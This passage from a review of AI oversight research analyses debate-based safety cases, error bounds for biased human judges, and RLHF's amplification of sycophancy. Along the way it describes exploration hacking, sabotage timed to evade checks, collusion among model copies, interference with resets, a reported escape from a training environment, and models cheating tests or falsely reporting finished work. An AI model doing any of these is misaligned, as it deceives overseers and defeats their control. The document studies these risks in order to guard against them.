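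### Four claims

To show that the agent is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can.
2. A system that debates this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below ε, a higher limit than ε′.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Skill at debate makes the agent safer only if the judge rewards correct answers. If the judge rewards persuasive nonsense, further training makes the agent better at producing it. A judge that rewards correct answers is still no reassurance if the agent hasn't learned to debate well.

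The agent might also hold back, and Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might keep quiet about a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know. One possible test is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get robust evidence of this kind, which they call a major gap. One critic thinks that closing the gap completely would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, because it would mean getting an AI system to reveal anything it knows that people could verify. If the judge is biased, preventing exploration hacking would also have a downside, because an agent that has explored every rewarding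 strategy has explored the ones that exploit the bias.

The limit on errors during deployment depends on both skill and a sound reward, because retraining uses the same kind of debate and the same judge. It also requires that mistakes do little harm before the next retraining. The final claim takes ε as given. If ε′ turned out to be 0.20 instead of 0.01, retraining would hold the error rate near 0.20, and a deployment designed for 0.01 might not be safe.

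### The footnote with two terms

Buhl and colleagues mostly treat outcomes as either acceptable or unacceptable. Their footnote gives a continuous version, in which regret is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is Christiano's bound, with the same stakes ρ and latency k. It limits the loss while the agent adapts to new kinds of questions. The second term is the earlier ρεT, with ε′ as the error rate. It limits the loss from errors that remain after the agent has adapted.

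Buhl and colleagues offer this in the footnote as a possible form of the overall claim and don't prove it. Online learning theory alone could show only that the agent comes close to the best debating policy, as scored by the judge. To reach a conclusion about true regret, they also need the claim that any policy this close to the best is wrong in at most ε′ of cases. ε′ therefore includes all the harm from the judge's bias.

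The error term ε′ comes from comparing the agent's outputs with those of an imaginary process, M. Buhl and colleagues use this comparison because nobody can check the outputs directly. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to decide at the end of every line, which would take far too much computation to run. A debate follows only one line, but if both debaters are good at anticipating the rest, its result should match M's. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who would win from the starting position, although it leaves out nearly all the possible moves.

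The agent can then be wrong because its debates depart from M. Training only approximates the best play, and some of M's answers may change when the probabilities fed into it change slightly. The protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind leaves such unstable questions unanswered, which is safe but unhelpful. Another danger is an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find in a feasible amount of time.

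The agent can also be wrong because M is wrong. The judges at the ends of the lines may share a bias. A debater may define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part won't notice. Better training brings the agent closer to M, so it reduces the errors that come from departing from M but not the mistakes M itself makes.

For the same reason, retraining during deployment keeps ε′ constant but does not reduce it. Retraining corrects only new mistakes that the judge recognises. The error rate could rise if the questions shift to topics that the judge understands less well.

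### When the second term overtakes the first

The two terms are equal when ρk√T = ρε′T. The stakes cancel, which leaves

T = k²/ε′².

With ε′ = 0.01, this is 10,000 decisions if k = 1 and 100 million if k = 100. The table takes ρ as 1 and ignores constants:

| Decisions (T) | Cost of adapting, k = 1 | Cost of adapting, k = 100 | Remaining errors, ε′ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
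| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

An early crossover isn't necessarily a bad sign. Retraining more often reduces the adaptation term, which makes the crossover earlier but lowers the total bound at every T. Halving ε′ also lowers the bound, but the crossover then comes at four times the original T.

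When the crossover comes in calendar time depends on what counts as a decision, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run and works around the clock. Then 10,000 decisions take five days, but 100 million take about 137 years. The errors in the last column start on the first day, and at ε′ = 0.01 they amount to ten bad actions per run. The regret from adapting, by contrast, is an upper limit, and an agent that is already well trained when deployed may stay far below it.

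This bound also requires a different measurement than the earlier bound, 2BT, did. A developer could estimate B by testing the judge, at least on questions with known answers, but ε′ is a property of the trained agent. Buhl and colleagues give no formula for converting a bound on the judge's error into a value of ε′, and they say nobody yet knows what level of systematic error is low enough.

### What the judge has to get right

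Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They assume that random errors average out over training, and worry only about systematic ones. This assumption is reasonable when new people judge each debate, but the sketch uses a model that simulates them. If its developers fit the model once to a limited set of human verdicts, chance errors in those verdicts can become systematic errors in the model. These errors then recur in every debate and no longer average out.

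The human judges' own systematic error must also be bounded. In mathematics, a developer can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but people who judge proofs well may still judge research plans badly. Where no answers are known, the developer can only check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show familiar biases, so it would miss unfamiliar ones.

The simulation must also not add too much error. If people's scores are off by at most 0.02 and the model's scores differ from theirs by at most 0.01, the agent trains on scores that are off by at most 0.03. The main worry is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent people's scores, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that the judge model isn't capable enough to do this, but are unsure whether that argument will work for more capable judges.

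Finally, they restrict the questions to a domain where they expect people to be less biased. The agent works on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and the developers exclude questions that involve value judgements. Moral and emotional biases probably matter less there, but Buhl and colleagues still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning.

All of these limits have to hold for the questions that debates put to the judge. A judge may answer 99% of ordinary research questions correctly, giving an error fraction δ of 0.01, and still do much worse on questions that a debater has chosen in order to win. In that case, ε′ could be far higher than 0.01. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for debate protocols that still work when some judgements are wrong.

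### How many bad actions does harm take?

The errors that remain after training are the ones the judge misses, so nobody knows what they are or how much harm they do. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat each one as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. The 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team explains why this caution makes sense. Learning theory normally treats failures as a random sample of cases, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might control when they happen.

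Under this assumption, safety depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues consider false research papers, malicious code hidden in files that leave the datacentre, and escape by the agent, but analyse only the false papers in detail. To sabotage a piece of research, the agent might fake data or run a misleading experiment. It would have to get each step past the debates about its actions, and then get the paper past the checker every time. For a run of n actions, the developer calculates the probability that at least Z are bad.

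They give no figures, so take n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and Z = 30. On average a run contains ten bad actions, a third of the number needed. Whether that margin is safe depends on how the errors fall:

| How errors occur within a run | Average bad actions | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 1,000 actions fails independently | 10 | About 1 in 5 million |
| Actions fail together in blocks of 10 | 10 | About 8% |
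| Actions fail together in blocks of 50 | 10 | About 18% |

In each row, every action has a 1% chance of being bad, and the blocks fail independently. The rows differ only in block size. Systematic bias naturally produces blocks like these. If the judge overrates a flawed statistical test, every action that relies on the test is wrong, and the judge approves them all.

An agent that chooses when to make errors could do even worse. It might make no mistakes in nine runs and then take 100 bad actions in the tenth, for an average error rate of exactly 1%. If the judge approves those actions, retraining won't prevent them. To rule this out, the developer would need a limit on errors within every single run, which is much more demanding than a limit on the long-run average.

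Clustering weakens the checker in the same way. Suppose one debate passes a false paper 10% of the time. If five debates were independent, one false paper in 100,000 would pass them all. But if the 10% that pass are papers that exploit a fixed blind spot in the judge, they pass every debate, and the four extra debates catch none of them.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. At ten bad actions per run, three runs reach 30 on average, and five almost certainly exceed it. The developers reset the datacentre to keep the runs separate, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also settle on the same plan without communicating, because they reason alike. Isolation has failed elsewhere. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out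 of a restricted training environment in September 2026 and gained limited internet access. The incident bears on the risk management described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026.

Even after a perfect reset, researchers keep reading the papers and building on them, so several slightly misleading papers can add up to a serious mistake. Buhl and colleagues list this kind of slow sabotage as a possible defeater. In a discussion of the sketch, a co-author said its weakest part was the claim that the deployment is low-stakes.

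### Alignment research may be a bad domain for human judges

The sketch includes alignment research among the agent's tasks, and the most direct objection is that people may not be able to judge that work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes three of the sketch's four authors, argues that alignment research is full of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An AI company that relied on automated research could therefore conclude that a dangerous system was safe, even if none of its research agents had tried to deceive anyone.

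One such task is judging what an experiment shows about alignment. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Scientists have often been wrong about this kind of question. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Physics could recover because the mistake did no great harm in the meantime. Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt if an optimistic assessment leads a company to deploy a misaligned system.

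Another such task is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose that scheming seems 50% likely beforehand, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on the same doubtful theory of how AI systems behave, together they might be worth no more than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. An assessment that treated them as independent would then be badly wrong, even if every paper were correct up to its stated uncertainty.

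Debate does not handle this problem well. It breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose parts are easy to recombine, whereas a safety assessment requires combining probabilities that depend on each other in ways nobody fully understands. Running every possible debate, as M does, wouldn't help if the judges still counted the ten papers as ten independent pieces of evidence. There is currently no good reason to expect ε′ to be small for questions of this kind.

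Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as putting a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would alert the model taking the test. Copies of an agent are also more likely to make the same errors, because they share weights and training data.

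Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on AI models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. These figures are evidence that models will present bad work as good, but they are weaker evidence about undetected bias, since the developers detected the cheating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are fairly easy to catch for now.

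Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about part of the field. Much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, although Carlsmith thinks some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because ε′ can differ from one research question to the next. An experiment could settle most of the sketch's own example questions, such as how to cache context. A developer might have good evidence that ε′ is small for those questions, but no such evidence for whether the next system is safe to deploy. Using a single ε′ for all AI research would hide this difference.

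### The authors' replies and hopes

Bowkis and colleagues don't conclude that automated alignment research is hopeless. They see two main ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. One is to train them on related tasks with reliable answers and count on the skill carrying over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then design better ones. But someone must be able to either predict that the skill will carry over or evaluate the harder task, and evaluating that task was the original problem.

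The alternative is to improve the judging, through better processes or methods such as debate. Breaking up a hard question still leaves parts that need judgement, but it helps if people judge the parts better than the whole. It is an open question whether they do in alignment research. To make evidence easier to combine, Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to replace a large body of papers with a few new studies that capture the original findings. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People could read a handful of studies more carefully than hundreds, but a misleading theory behind the original papers could also distort the new studies.

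Buhl and colleagues had already written that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hope to improve the human input by giving judges better tools and choosing the right kind and number of judges. Debaters might also be able to block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

They also suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any of them, and generating many candidates to reduce the regret further. Debating first could catch a mistake before it does harm, which matters most when the stakes are high. However, if the same judge chooses among the candidates, a larger set gives it more chances to pick one that it overrates.

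Their most optimistic suggestion is that people may make fewer errors where errors would be more serious, so that the remaining errors are harmless. In the two-term bound, the average loss per remaining error would then be far below ρ. With ε′ = 0.01 and an average loss of 0.01ρ per error, a million decisions would lose 100ρ instead of 10,000ρ. The safety case assumes the worst case because a system that seeks out harmful errors would push the average loss back towards ρ.

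Finding out which is closer to the truth requires tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or completed research that is too recent for the AI model to have seen. They also propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers would then record how serious the missed errors are.

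## Debate protocols that tolerate some wrong human judgements

The argument of Buhl and colleagues requires a limit on the output error fraction ε, the fraction of the trained system's outputs that are wrong. Tests of the judge can at best reveal the judge error fraction δ, the fraction of questions the judge answers wrongly. How much δ raises ε depends partly on the rules of the debate. Since 2025, theorists have looked for rules under which a few wrong judgements leave the outcome unchanged.

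### The human as an oracle

Debate theory starts from a full procedure, like M in the previous section, that splits a hard question into a tree of smaller and smaller sub-questions and asks a human the questions at the ends of the branches. A debate then replaces this procedure. One AI system, the defender, argues for a claim, and another, the critic, tries to refute it. They follow a single branch, so the human has to answer only the question at its end.

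The theory models the human as an oracle, H, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Irving lets the answers vary at random, as people's answers do, while most of the theorems assume a fixed yes or no. A debate counts as correct if it reaches the result that the full procedure would have reached with H's answers. If reviewers would approve a flawed study, "this study is sound" counts as true in the theorems. Correctness relative to H corresponds to judged reward in the earlier sections, and proving it doesn't show how often H is wrong.

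Whether one wrong answer from the human judge, H, changes the result can depend on the margin. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. If H wrongly rejects one of them, the remaining 65 are still a majority. If only 50 studies supported the claim, the same error would leave 49 and reverse the result.

The same δ can therefore lead to very different values of ε. A judge who errs at random on 1% of questions will almost never reject the claim with 66 supporting studies. But if a true claim has 99 parts that must all be true, as in a long proof, the same judge will wrongly reject at least one part 63% of the time.

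### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving begins with a procedure that would be safe if the human, H, made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. The proposal assumes that H is wrong on at most a δ-fraction of questions (ε in Irving's notation), but not that anyone knows which ones. Errors on known questions would need other remedies.

An extra rule in the debate lets the critic choose up to a δ-fraction of the questions to reject. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, the critic may replace the human's answer with any other.

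If the human's errors fit within that allowance, the critic can reject the questions the human gets wrong and fill in the right answers, so a false claim that depends on human error loses. The critic can also replace correct answers with false ones, so a true claim wins only if it survives those replacements too. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to a δ-fraction of errors.

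If δ is 5% and the 99 studies are the only questions that count, the critic can rewrite four answers. A claim with 66 supporting studies keeps at least 62 and wins, while one with 53 drops to 49 and loses. A claim that needs all 99 parts to be true always loses. The rule rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a critic can reject only sets of questions it can describe efficiently. Irving expects something meaningful still holds, but isn't confident.

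### A δ-fraction of which questions?

The critic got four rewrites because δ was 5% and applied to the 99 questions in one debate. If δ applied instead to 10,000 questions of the kind people normally answer, the critic would get 500 rewrites and could rewrite the entire debate.

Applying δ to the questions that come up in debates avoids this problem only if few of them are relevant to any one claim's rivals. People may also be wrong about far more than δ of these questions. Irving points out that trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, most of which fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. Suppose that 2% of ordinary questions are about statistics, and that people get half of those wrong and all others right. Their overall error rate is 1%. If the debaters learn to end 80% of debates on a statistics question of the same difficulty, the error rate rises to 40%.

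Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases, the limit on human error is still an assumption. In a comment on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley added that errors also depend on whether the person is tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a particular direction. A single δ for each kind of question doesn't account for these conditions or for the direction of the errors.

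A complete list of rejected questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of the critic and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time so that its answers stay consistent. Sampling questions at random would show whether it rejects too many. But the frozen copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to build up its choices gradually, because different branches of the tree can lead to the same question.

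Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how anyone could verify δ for questions with no known answers, and offered an analogy that suggests the rule is too strict. The analogy replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program halts. The debate is about one program, but δ applies equally to all possible programs. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so the critic can rewrite all of them. The defender then loses unless it can prove its claim without the oracle, even though the oracle never errs.

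Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether the critic chooses its rejections after seeing the question. It does in the frozen-copy version. Making the critic choose earlier would weaken the objection, but the critic would then have to prepare for every possible question.

Irving's reply dealt only with how to set δ and did not address the halting example. Where larger teams with more time and expertise give more accurate answers, developers can compare ordinary judgements with those teams' answers, if they know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they could raise δ until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", because it sets δ by what is competitive and not by what is safe.

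### Stable arguments

Another line of work restricts the arguments that the defender can use. It began as an attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. For example, a dishonest defender might claim that a very large number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but to say which range claim is false, the critic would have to factor the number, which can be infeasible.

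*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each sub-claim instead of having to find the flaw. The defender, or prover, picks a sub-claim and predicts whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover then splits that sub-claim further, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one. The prover earns reward for correct predictions. If one of 99 sub-claims is flawed and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1-in-99 chance of being false, and the prover can't find a probability that is far off.

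A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the claim requires all 99 of its parts to be true, and they are. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false and is equally likely to be any of them. The probability it gives for each part is then off by only about 1%, but together its estimates imply that the claim is certainly false. An honest prover needs an argument in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole claim.

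Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. Their stability parameter is written s below, because their symbol, ρ, already denotes the stakes. If each sub-claim is judged wrongly with probability at most p, the main claim is judged wrongly with probability at most s·p, however the errors are linked. The value of s is 99 for a claim that needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, and about 4 for one that needs only a majority when two-thirds are true. A July 2026 revision corrected the original definition, which had used the probability of each sub-claim given the others and had led to a mistake in the main theorem.

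Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover that knows the answers and has a stable argument can guarantee itself a certain reward. If a prover often lies, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's average reward below that level. Only the honest prover's guarantee requires stability, so without it the protocol rejects some true claims but still discourages false ones. The result holds on average over many questions and assumes that the estimator can adapt to the prover's strategy.

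Some true claims may have no stable argument. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes objected that the original definition of stability excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof. The corrected definition allows some accumulation, but long proofs still have a large s. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts and using debate for the fuzzier ones. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, expects most practical arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to spell out what the question means before weighing any evidence, and a mistake in that step could ruin everything that follows.

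### Checking a majority by sampling

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turned stability into a simpler protocol. At each level:

1. The defender splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, the defender loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

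At the bottom, the human judges the final question, and the defender wins if its answer matches.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, s. To calculate it, each sub-claim is given a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is s. If the critic picks sub-claims in proportion to those weights, it has at least a 1/s chance of picking one from any such set.

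With 66 of 99 sub-claims true, at least 17 must be false to reverse the majority, since 66 − 17 = 49. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the defender is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 are false, so a random pick finds a false one at least 26% of the time. With 50 true, one false sub-claim is enough, and the critic might have to check all 50:

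| Defender's claim | False sub-claims needed to reverse it | Sensitivity s | Critic's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 true, majority needed | 41 | 2.2 | At least 46% |
| 66 of 99 true, majority needed | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| 99 of 99 true, all needed | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

Over d levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/sᵈ. For s = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, even though the full tree has 970,299 final questions. An honest defender never loses, so the developers can repeat the debate and reject the claim if the defender loses once. With about 290 repetitions, the critic catches a false claim 99% of the time.

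Li and colleagues prove this for every individual question, not only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, and the researchers expect this to make training more stable. The critic only has to understand how the argument is structured, not which sub-claims are false.

### What stability does for a biased judge

All these theorems are about correctness relative to H. Both groups say people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right, and the sensitivity limit rules such arguments out. But neither group proves a result about judges who are wrong by the true standard.

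The proof by Li and colleagues can nevertheless supply one. Suppose the defender has learned to give only final answers that the judge will approve, yet the main claim is false. If true answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim correctly, some of the approved answers must be false, and the critic's sampling reaches one of them with probability at least 1/sᵈ. The judge is therefore wrong on at least that share of the final questions in every debate with a wrong outcome. Averaged over all debates,

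ε ≤ sᵈδ,

where δ is the judge's error fraction on the questions that trained debaters actually bring. With s = 4 and δ = 0.01, ε is at most 0.04 for one level, but the limit is 0.64 for three. The limit rises quickly because a few errors can do a lot of damage if they fall in the right places. In a three-level tree where 66 of 99 sub-claims are true at every step, 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 wrong judgements can reverse the result, which is about 0.5% of the final questions.

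A shared bias can easily put errors where the defender needs them. Suppose that only 40 of the 99 studies are sound and support a claim, but the judge also approves 26 others that use the same flawed statistical test. The defender lists all 66. The argument passes the sensitivity check, and the judge approves whichever study the critic picks. Repeating the debate 290 times gives the same result. If 2.5% of debates are like this one and the judge makes no other errors, δ is about 1% and ε is 2.5%.

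Independent errors are far less harmful than correlated ones. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a claim, and the judge has a 10% chance of misjudging each study, independently of the others. The chance that a majority no longer appears to support the claim is below 1 in 10,000. If instead the 66 studies all use one method, and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting that method, the chance of losing the majority is 10%.

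Even scattered errors affect what the defender learns. If the judge wrongly rejects three of the 66 sound studies, a defender that lists all 66 will almost certainly lose at least once in 290 repetitions. Listing only the 63 that the judge accepts is safer and still gives a majority. The main conclusion is still right, but the defender has learned to predict the judge's verdict on each study rather than whether the study is sound.

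Charlie Steiner raised the problem of bias when Brown-Cohen and Irving presented their protocol. Suppose people always rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover writes the sub-claims, so it can choose their tone. An estimator must then either predict the human's ratings and give inconsistent probabilities, which the prover can exploit, or stay consistent and disagree with the human. Irving replied that a biased human can make even the full, unshortened procedure unsafe, and called this a big issue. He hoped protocols could be made robust to some kinds of systematic error.

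Brown-Cohen and Irving also note that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent pieces of evidence. But they ask whether a human judge can reliably tell if even three pieces are independent. The ten papers in the previous section raise the same difficulty. The Alignment Project adds that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

### Spot checks without a critic

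In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that some computations need only one AI system and no opponent. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when up to a given fraction of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because a result that depends on every human answer being right wouldn't mean much.

In their simplest protocol for such computations, the AI runs the whole computation and commits to a list of every question and answer, using a cryptographic code that prevents later changes. It proves that the output follows from the list. The verifier then picks entries at random and asks the human those questions. If the output stays correct with 5% of the answers wrong, 40 checks are enough. A list with more than 5% false answers passes all 40 checks less than 13% of the time, and repeating the protocol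 lowers that further. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is the special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has equal weight.

The checks compare the list with the human's answers, so human errors count toward the 5%. If people are wrong on 2% of the questions in the computation, the AI's false entries can safely make up only another 3%, and the verifier needs about 67 checks instead of 40. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but this helps only with errors that most people don't share.

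The protocol requires an explicit description of the computation in advance, so it doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do. Chen and colleagues leave those tasks as an open problem, and they have not yet tested how many realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### The limits of a black box

Li and colleagues prove that a protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can't handle sensitive arguments with only a few answers from the oracle. Their lower bound holds even if the verifier sees the whole tree and an honest critic helps it. If the sensitivity is at least s at every step and the final questions are all different, a verifier that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8sᵈ oracle answers, counting those the critic looks up. For three levels (d = 3), that is about 51 answers when s is 4 and 100,000 when s is 50.

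The proof compares two oracles that lead to opposite conclusions. They differ only on a set of questions the verifier is unlikely to ask, so the verifier usually sees the same answers from both. The number of answers needed matches the number the protocol uses, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so no black-box protocol can do substantially better on the same tree of sub-claims.

Further progress would require some knowledge of how the oracle's answers relate to one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of answers that follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that a false version would disagree with it almost everywhere. The verifier then needs only one answer, at a random point, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. This may work for a database, which a standard method can convert into such a polynomial. Li and colleagues doubt that similar techniques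 could work for people, because using them would essentially require reading the code behind human judgement.

The lower bound concerns the resources needed to catch a defender whose answers differ from the oracle's. Handling a biased oracle requires a different kind of structure, namely some knowledge of where its answers are wrong. The Alignment Project lists as an open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

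## Sycophancy: a rater bias that training learned and strengthened

Most of the debate protocols in the previous section exist only on paper, but developers already use preference training on the chatbots they sell. Researchers have closely studied one bias of its raters, who tend to favour answers that agree with the user. A model that learns from their ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". A sycophantic model agrees, while a corrective answer explains that muscle can't turn into fat. A model that gets the question wrong without any hint from the user is mistaken, not sycophantic. Some researchers also count empty praise and emotional validation as sycophancy, but the theory below covers only agreement with false beliefs.

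### A policy tilted towards reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as. Formally, the training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model),

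where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β is the optimisation strength. When β is large, moving away from the starting model costs little. The policy that maximises this expression is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

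Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers earn 0.2 more reward than corrective ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). At β = 5, this factor is 2.7, and the model agrees about 54% of the time. At β = 20, the factor is 55, and the model agrees 96% of the time.

The general theorem covers any behaviour g, such as a variable that is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't:

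average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, so training increases a behaviour exactly when answers that show it tend to have high values of e^(βr). In the example with β = 5, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36 and Z is 1.52. The change is 0.36 / 1.52 = 0.24, which takes agreement from 30% to 54%.

The factor that equals 0.3 × 0.7 in this example is close to zero for a model that almost never or almost always agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from this kind of amplification. This holds only under moderate optimisation. With the same reward advantage, a model that starts at 1% agreement rises to 2.7% at β = 5 but to 36% at β = 20.

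For very small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement increases if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrective ones. At β = 0.5, the predicted change is 0.5 × 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.021, or about two percentage points.

Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on average scores, so it can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average. In a variant of an example from Shapira and colleagues, corrective answers always score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 2. Agreement starts at 30%, falls to 8% at β = 2, and rises to 99% at β = 10. A developer who tested only at β = 2 would think that training had nearly eliminated sycophancy.

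Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, the change in behaviour is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking matters here. If every agreeing answer outranks every corrective one, the user gets a correction only when all N answers are corrective. With 30% agreement at the start, that makes the final rate 76% for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16. A reward advantage of 0.002 would have the same effect as one of 0.2.

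### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a corrective one can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. This average equals the gap in mean reward if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity.

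A gap of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A developer could easily overlook a preference that small in the data, but it is enough to produce 96% agreement at β = 20.

But a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, yet its average log-odds is −0.09 because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweighs the small positive log-odds of the other nine. Very weak optimisation would reduce agreement slightly, but at β = 5 the more popular agreeing answers would become common enough to raise agreement from 30% to 75%.

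Real raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the theorem needs a margin. If the reward model's predicted preferences are off by two percentage points on average, and all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the raters' average log-odds must exceed about 0.22 to guarantee a gap. The 55% preference would fall just short.

Raters may prefer a wrong answer because they find agreement kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress at work may be another source of bias, because it may change which answers raters reward. If working conditions push all the raters the same way, extra ratings won't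 cancel the shift. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

### How often reward models favour agreement

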